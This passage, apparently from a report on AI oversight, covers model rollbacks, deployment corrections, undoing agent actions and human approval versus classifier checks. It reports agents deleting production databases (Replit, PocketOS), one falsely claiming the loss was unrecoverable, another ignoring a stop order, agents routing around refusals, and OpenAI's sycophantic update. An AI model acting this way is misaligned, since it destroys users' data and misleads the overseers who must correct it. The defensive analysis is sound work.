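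OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

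Before release, the update did generally well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

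OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*. Four of them said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH by hand and thought it felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. Managers chose to go by the good user metrics despite the testers' unease.

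| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Saturday and Sunday, 26–27 April | Users complain; staff watch early usage and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
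| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow later that day |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt change was a quick patch of the kind Hilton distrusts, but it removed much of the harm overnight, and OpenAI did not treat it as a substitute for the rollback.

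The rollback worked, and all of this took less than a week. But OpenAI failed to catch the fault beforehand, although it had far more traffic than the canary calculation requires and the fault was common. The A/B test failed because flattery raised the figures OpenAI was using to judge the update. An automatic trigger tied to those figures would not have stopped HH either. The human testers noticed the problem but could not quantify it or stop the release. The programmer Simon Willison drew much the same conclusion in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage and thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule human checks.

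OpenAI rolled back to GG, an update from late March that was itself flawed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced GPT-4o as the default only in August. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Its count does not separate the cases by version, so it cannot show how many a rollback to an older version might have prevented.

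OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

### Knight Capital and a rollback that made things worse

Rolling back on suspicion is a good rule only if the old version can safely handle current requests. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital removed new code during an emergency, which increased its losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

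Knight had an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A flag switched on one of the router's functions, called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares, and nobody tested Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Engineers reused the old flag to switch on the new code, and meant to delete Power Peg. They installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check. Installing in stages gave little protection, because the servers had no orders of the new kind to process until the programme started on 1 August.

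That morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

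The staff had restored the old code, but the flag kept its new meaning. An AI service can fail in the same way if it restores an older model while other software keeps sending it prompts, tool descriptions or data meant for the newer one. Stopping the router would have been safer than changing its code while it traded, but Knight had no procedure for halting it and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It did have an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

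Knight also had a warning before trading opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The company paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### When going back is impossible or expensive

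A laboratory that lets people download a model's weights cannot take the model back. It can publish a corrected version and ask users to switch, but the old copies keep working. This helps companies that use the model, because a company with its own copy of last year's weights can return to that version even if the laboratory no longer supports it.

Customers who use a model over the internet depend on the laboratory to keep old versions running, and each version takes up chips. Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a collection of news summaries, reports that OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would remove a version of GPT-4o from its developer platform on 16 February 2026. Once a version is removed, a developer who finds a fault in its replacement has to switch to another model and test the whole system again.

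A rollback can also break software that depends on the newer model. If the shop has built its refund agent around an ability introduced in the newest model, the agent will stop working when the laboratory rolls back. Hilton suggests assuming that any supplier may go back one version. A team that needs a feature from version 5 would wait until the supplier runs version 6, so that a rollback to 5 would keep the feature. Few product managers will want to wait when a competitor has already launched.

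Users can become attached to a model's manner as well. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT later told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5%. That was a change to a newer model, but a rollback can meet the same resistance if people like the version being withdrawn.

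Removing a model is easiest soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it produced toxic messages, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that, more recently, Google Earth dropped an AI feature after a day and Meta withdrew an Instagram photo tool after a week. These withdrawals show that the companies could still remove their products, but also that any checks they ran had not prevented the release.

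### Deployment corrections

Withdrawing everything or restoring everything are the two extremes, and a laboratory often has milder choices. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, gave these measures a common name and borrowed a procedure for them from cybersecurity. They sorted the measures into five types:

- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account or keeping access only for approved customers;
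- limits on how often people can use the model;
- restrictions on abilities or features, such as filtering dangerous outputs;
- restrictions on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, from removing the model from the market to destroying it.

In this scheme, rollback is a fallback. In one example, a developer learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to approved customers whose safety depends on it and gives everyone else the previous generation until the problem is fixed. Shutdown can also cover earlier versions when nobody knows whether they share the fault.

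The procedure has four stages. In preparation, the developer decides which events will lead to a correction and who may order one, and arranges fallbacks with customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. It then monitors the model, carries out a correction when necessary, and afterwards repairs the model and reviews what happened. O'Brien and colleagues wanted contracts to allow for corrections in advance, so that customers would expect them. They acknowledged that a company might hesitate, because a shutdown can break customers' products and send those customers to a less cautious competitor. The scheme covers only models whose access the developer controls, because most of the restrictions cannot be enforced once people have downloaded the weights.

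Later work has changed the idea little. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list as one layer among several defences. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats cutting off access as the main emergency response and cites Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's images of people. Some companies have adopted similar language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker Nvidia's policy, which mentions rolling a model back to a previous version or discontinuing it if serious misuse emerges, and recommends regular drills. The drills matter because a written policy does not prove that the company can do either quickly.

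There is less evidence about how well corrections work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and sort the responses in 9,705 entries from three collections of reported AI incidents. They started from other researchers' classification, built from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. It had no separate category for restrictions and rollbacks after an incident, so they added one. The study's figures cannot show how often rollbacks succeed, because press reports leave out most internal repairs and the study counts announced responses whether or not the company carried them out.

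*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still describes existing incident response as poorly suited to the most advanced AI. It calls for tested procedures for developers, customers and regulators, and for tools that automatically return a system to "known-safe checkpoints". Someone must first establish that those checkpoints are safe. In April 2025, an automatic rollback to the previous version would have restored GG.

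## Action reversal: undoing what an agent has done

Rolling back the shop's refund agent leaves its mistaken payments in place. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates an agent's changes to its own context (the text it has read and written so far) from its changes to the outside world. An operator can always restore an earlier context by cutting off the later text, but whether anyone can undo a change to the outside world depends on what the agent did.

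Restoring only the agent can add to the damage. If its context is rolled back to just before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the working environment together, and keeps notes on the abandoned attempt for the agent to use.

### Which actions people can undo

Actions fall roughly into three classes.

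| Class | Example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent edits a file of product descriptions | Putting back a saved copy |
| Reversible at a cost | The agent pays €80 to the wrong customer | Staff time, perhaps a fee, and the customer's cooperation |
| Irreversible | The agent emails one customer's record to another | Nothing can make the recipient forget it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, adding one for actions that change nothing and one for actions that are hard to recover from because somebody else must help or the effort has no clear limit. It calls an action fully reversible only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible can restore it without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The leaked record fails the last condition even if the shop deletes the email.

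They labelled 536 tools that agents can call. Of these, 333 change nothing, and they classed 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were more severe than the draft. People evidently find it hard to agree on what counts as reversible, so the 115 is a rough figure.

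A tool's name is also a poor guide to whether its action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A company that wants to let an agent close tabs freely would have to test its own browser and forms.

### Techniques for undoing changes

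A snapshot is a complete copy of data at one moment. Restoring it is simple, but it also removes everything people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited another. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

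A log of changes lists each action in order, so that staff can undo them by working backwards from the last one. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) gives every action an identifier, a time, a source, a destination and a note of whether it finished. The log must also contain the old values, because staff can't recreate an order from an entry that reads only "deleted order 512".

A transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. If the refund agent records a refund but then fails to update the stock count, the database discards both changes. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task, which takes effect only if the result meets set conditions. The protection ends once the database commits the changes, making them permanent. Waghmare and Sufi tried a database tool that commits each change immediately, so their later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

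After that point, the shop needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one, such as reclaiming a payment. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 for jobs too long to fit in one transaction. *POLAR* (2026) describes a recent version for agents, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails.

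With delayed deletion, the system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, often a day or two. This protects against a mistaken command from a person or an agent, but uses some extra storage. It works only if every way of deleting the data has the same delay.

Separating test data from live data makes many mistakes harmless, though it doesn't undo them. The agent works on a copy, which the team throws away if the agent ruins it. Test and live data need different passwords or access tokens, because an agent that finds a token for the live data can reach it.

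### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted the live database. According to Fortune, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

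The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts about what happened after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, but Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. The agent was a poor source on whether the damage could be repaired, and if Lemkin had accepted its answer, a recoverable mistake could have become a permanent loss.

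The freeze was only an instruction Lemkin had given the agent, and nothing in the software blocked a destructive command. He wrote on 20 July that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke it again seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Fortune reports three changes:

- automatic separation of development databases from production databases;
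- improvements to the rollback system;
- a planning-only mode, then still in development, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking the live code.

In *Rethinking Autonomy*, Navneet and Chandra (2025) also blame the lack of separation, along with excessive permissions and the absence of a human check on critical operations.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a password or token did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

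To do this, the agent used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. A single command deleted the live database in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so Crane believed they were gone too. When asked why it had done this, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though that may not be the true cause.

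PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, the newest Crane could find, which lacked every recent reservation and new account. On Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Then, on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message included in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

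In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Railway most likely restored the off-site copy, but neither company's account confirms this.

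TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that a Railway employee attributed much of the three-day delay to a support engineer who thought somebody was already dealing with the request.

Before the incident, Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command through an older programming interface that erased data at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that they could not, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types of token but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

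| Protection | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live data | Missing | Present, but the token gave access to both |
| Delayed deletion | Not reported | On the website, but not in the programming interface |
| A surviving copy | Yes, though the agent denied it | Yes, though the customer could not find it |

Replit mainly lacked separation between test and production environments. PocketOS had a test environment, but it lacked an access token limited to the task and a delay on deletions made through the route the agent used. In both cases the data survived, but the customer had reason to think it was lost. A practice restore beforehand could have prevented that mistake. Restoring the data at PocketOS could not undo the disruption to the rental companies, which had already worked through a weekend without their records.

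### Research on undo for agents

Before either incident, researchers had proposed undo as a basis for trusting agents. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check its code beforehand. Their system therefore let a language model act first and gave the user a way to reverse the result. If an action could not be reversed, such as sending an email, the system limited the possible damage by restricting what the model could access.

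GoEX offered two ways to undo an action. In one, a language model wrote a reverse command for each action, and for databases and files the system first tested the action and its reverse on a small copy. In the other, the system used database transactions or the version-control program Git to return to a saved state. Returning to a saved state gives a firmer guarantee, but an open transaction can keep other users waiting. Patil and colleagues reported no success rates for either method.

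Later evidence favours restoring a saved state over writing an undo. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed an agent's prompt, hid the old one and asked a program to write an undo. None of the three resulting prompts restored the original behaviour, but a saved copy did. The experiment concerns an agent's own instructions, so it offers little evidence about reversing a payment, but it shows that a plausible undo can fail to restore the original behaviour.

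A standard undo command can also fail in unusual conditions. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool save a change in Git and then applied the documented undo, which removes the latest change. This worked in ordinary cases, but when a colleague had saved something in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's change from the latest version and left the agent's in place.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by postponing the effects of an agent's actions. It puts file changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and other outgoing actions in a queue. When the task ends, it checks the whole sequence of actions, then either applies the file changes and releases the queue or discards both. Before then, undoing file changes only requires discarding the shadow copy.

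They compared this with Git in 15 trials based on five scripted failures, and then checked whether the interrupted work could resume.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 12 of 15 |

Git restore left a median of 73 differences behind because it ignores untracked files. The last column matters more than a few milliseconds' difference in speed.

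Chen and colleagues also ran 45 workflows that each contained a risk, such as a secret ending up in an outgoing message. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Existing defences stopped 14 and Cordon stopped all 45, although Cordon's designers wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks. When a person approved everything, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55. Cordon cannot undo a message after releasing it, and it covers only tools it can observe.

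STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, keeps a list of its actions and reverses failed repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Undo makes STRATUS better at repairs as well as safer, because a failed attempt no longer makes the next one harder.

These systems use separate software to undo actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that use a mouse and keyboard can return to an earlier state on their own. The researchers took a successful run, pushed the agent off course partway through and let it continue. They then replayed the remaining steps of the original run. If those steps still completed the task and the screen matched, the agent had restored the earlier state, including any settings a screenshot would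 not show.

Agents rarely tried to undo their actions, and EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit instructions to return to a particular state raised the models' success by about 18 percentage points on average, and helped general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 most. Adding a recovery step had a smaller effect on whole tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate rose from 39.4% to about 41.5%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, a drop within the variation between runs. Newer models may do better, but operators shouldn't assume that an agent will undo its own actions.

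Success is harder to define when nobody can fully reverse the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents 50 scenarios in which an agent has already exposed personal data, run malicious code or done similar damage. Human judges compare two recovery attempts and pick the better one, so the test can rank agents but doesn't measure how much of the harm they repaired.

There is still little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found any form of rollback in only 27. Even fewer covered reversing outside effects such as payments.

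### Whether undo can replace approval

If undo worked well enough, a company could let its agents act freely and correct mistakes later, which would spare its staff many approval prompts. Patil and colleagues came close to this position but conceded that checking afterwards is not always better. They wrote that a cook can judge a cake by tasting it, but someone producing an audit report may need to check the process.

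A small calculation shows where the claim holds. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and H the harm if nobody reverses it. As in the earlier loss formula, u is the share of the harm that undo removes and f is the clerk's false negative rate. Checking an action beforehand then saves on average

p × H × (1 − u) × (1 − f)

The check is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost. Suppose that p is 1%, f is 10%, and each check costs €0.50 of the clerk's time. These figures and the ones below are invented.

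| Action | H | u | Average saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | €50 | 0.98 | €0.01 |
| Make a payment | €200 | 0.50 | €0.90 |
| Delete the live database | €100,000 | 0.99 | €9 |
| Send out a customer's record | €10,000 | 0 | €90 |

Approval is unnecessary for the file because the action can be undone, but undo does nothing for the leaked record. Undo reverses almost all the harm to the database, but that harm is so large that the remaining 1% still justifies spending half a euro of a clerk's time on approval. The PocketOS deletion was similar, because even a full restore could not reverse the disruption to the rental companies that weekend.

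The value of u is also uncertain until somebody needs to undo an action. It falls if a mistake goes unnoticed, if a colleague has built on the faulty data or if the backup was on the deleted disk, whereas approval comes before any of these can happen.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how many approval requests the ability to undo actions would remove in practice. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent did harmless work, and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent for a person's approval. A simple rule requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895 requests. Their own rule, which uses the reversibility classes and also checks for leaks, would have produced 1,904. Adding saved copies of files reduced that to 1,903.

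That result depends on the tasks. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files qualified for a saved copy, and 14 of those came from a separate set of runs in which an attacker had tried to mislead the agent. A programming agent that mostly edits files might need far fewer approvals. The replay is still good evidence that adding undo to a mixed set of tools need not reduce approvals much, because many actions that require approval cannot be reversed from a saved copy.

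Organisations that run agents tend to combine ways of undoing actions with human approval beforehand. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, recommends that an operator confirm actions that change an instrument's state or that nobody can undo. Railway's own agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect, even though the company now delays deletion everywhere.

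A company that drops approval for reversible actions has to protect the means of undoing them. If the agent's token also lets it delete the snapshots or the log, one wrong command can make a reversible action irreversible, so the backups need separate credentials that the agent cannot find.

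## Human approval: when a person must agree first

Nobody can take back a customer's record once it reaches the wrong inbox, so the shop has to stop that kind of action before it happens, usually by requiring a person's approval. For example, when the refund agent prepares a €300 payment, the payment software holds it until a clerk clicks "approve" or "reject".

### What the reviewer needs

The clerk needs to know what the action will do, have enough time to consider it, understand refunds well enough to judge it, and be free to refuse. The software must not carry out an action the clerk has refused. If any of these conditions fails, the approval step is only a formality.

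Agents that write and run software often give reviewers poor information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A plan for the whole task or a before-and-after comparison of a file gives users more information.

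A prompt can also offer more than two choices. Bengio and colleagues describe Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which lets a person change the details of a proposed action or add missing context before it goes ahead. A clerk could correct a refund from €300 to €30 instead of rejecting it and waiting for the agent to try again.

A person's competence to approve an action depends partly on how the prompt describes it. Someone who has handled refunds for years may not know what a database command does. The technical names of an agent's tools do not reveal everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, designed a permission system around those consequences. The approver's authority to refuse depends on the workplace, because a clerk with the formal right to refuse may still hesitate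 if the manager counts every rejection as a delay.

Some refusals have no effect. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop. As with the code freeze at Replit, no software enforced the rule. Even an enforced refusal may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If the clerk rejects a €300 refund, the agent might make two payments of €150, each below the shop's €200 threshold for approval.

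### How much time each decision gets

The time available for each decision is easy to calculate:

time per item = number of reviewers × working time / number of items

One clerk who works eight hours has 28,800 seconds.

| Requests a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2.9 seconds |

If a proper check takes two minutes, the clerk can do 240 in an eight-hour day. When the agent starts handling 1,000 a day, the shop needs five clerks. Otherwise, customers wait or the checks get worse, and a manager under pressure to deploy is likely to notice the waiting first.

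Software teams have the same problem. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One, a software architect, estimated that reviewing AI-generated code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that rate, one agent working continuously would keep three or four reviewers busy, and a team with five agents would need 15 to 20. This is one person's estimate, but even if review took only as long as generation, each agent would still keep one reviewer busy.

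A lawsuit against Cigna, an American health insurer, concerns its use of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a process that identifies claims that do not meet its requirements. Cigna's doctors sign off on the denials. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). ProPublica also found that the doctors could reject a claim without opening the patient's file, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) includes an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

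No one can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were confirming decisions in bulk. Cigna calls ProPublica's report misleading. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a Cigna statement that the process covers common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Whether PxDx counts as AI has little bearing on whether 1.2 seconds is enough for a review, but the kind of claim does matter, since checking whether two codes match takes less judgement than assessing a patient's needs.

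The courts have not settled the dispute. In 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but found that the plaintiffs had not yet stated a valid claim for denial of benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

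### What an acceptance rate can show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These acceptance rates alone do not prove that users are careless. If 50 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only those 50 and have an acceptance rate of 99.5%. Someone who approved everything without reading would have a rate of 100%, only half a percentage point higher. Users also reject harmless requests because they want the work done differently, so a person can have a fairly low acceptance rate and still miss the dangerous ones. The more important measure is the false negative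 rate, the share of dangerous requests that users approve, and measuring it requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked for permission. A research company gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers who did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

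The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse during the session, since the stakes stayed the same. Approval fatigue explains the decline, although paid testers may also have been bored.

Users pay more attention to some approval requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Plans probably need changing more often, so the gap does not measure attention directly, but it shows that many of the people who click through commands will object when the decision is meaningful.

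Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in open-source projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, the higher approval rate may have been justified.

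Practitioners' accounts support the habit explanation. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Many users turn prompts off altogether. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second system's routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous request, even though the system seems more cautious.

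### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which software makes most permission decisions. It launched in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. Auto mode allows reading files and editing them inside the project without a check, partly because developers can review and undo such edits later. A classifier, itself a language model, checks riskier actions such as running commands or contacting outside services.

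The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue its way past the check. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier's first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block each action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

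Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Take 10,000 actions again, with 50 of them dangerous:

dangerous actions let through = 0.17 × 50 = 8.5

harmless actions blocked = 0.004 × 9,950 ≈ 40

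Together, the two stages let 8 or 9 dangerous actions through and block about 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would let about 3 dangerous actions through but block around 850 harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so between 5 and 15 dangerous actions could get through in the example. The sample also leaves out any danger that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

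In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

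When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. A false positive therefore usually means only one retry, but the agent also has several chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier.

The classifier did much better than the testers on the planted commands, blocking 937 of 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

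In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still advised people to review changes to them themselves. That advice is consistent with making auto mode the default, because the classifier outperforms people who click through prompts, while a careful expert might catch some of the 17% it misses.

Limiting what an agent can reach also reduces the need for approval prompts. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can work freely without affecting anything outside. Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites this figure but warns that a sandbox protects users only if somebody has configured it correctly.

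### Letting people set the rules in advance

Another way to avoid repeated questions is to have users decide beforehand what the agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

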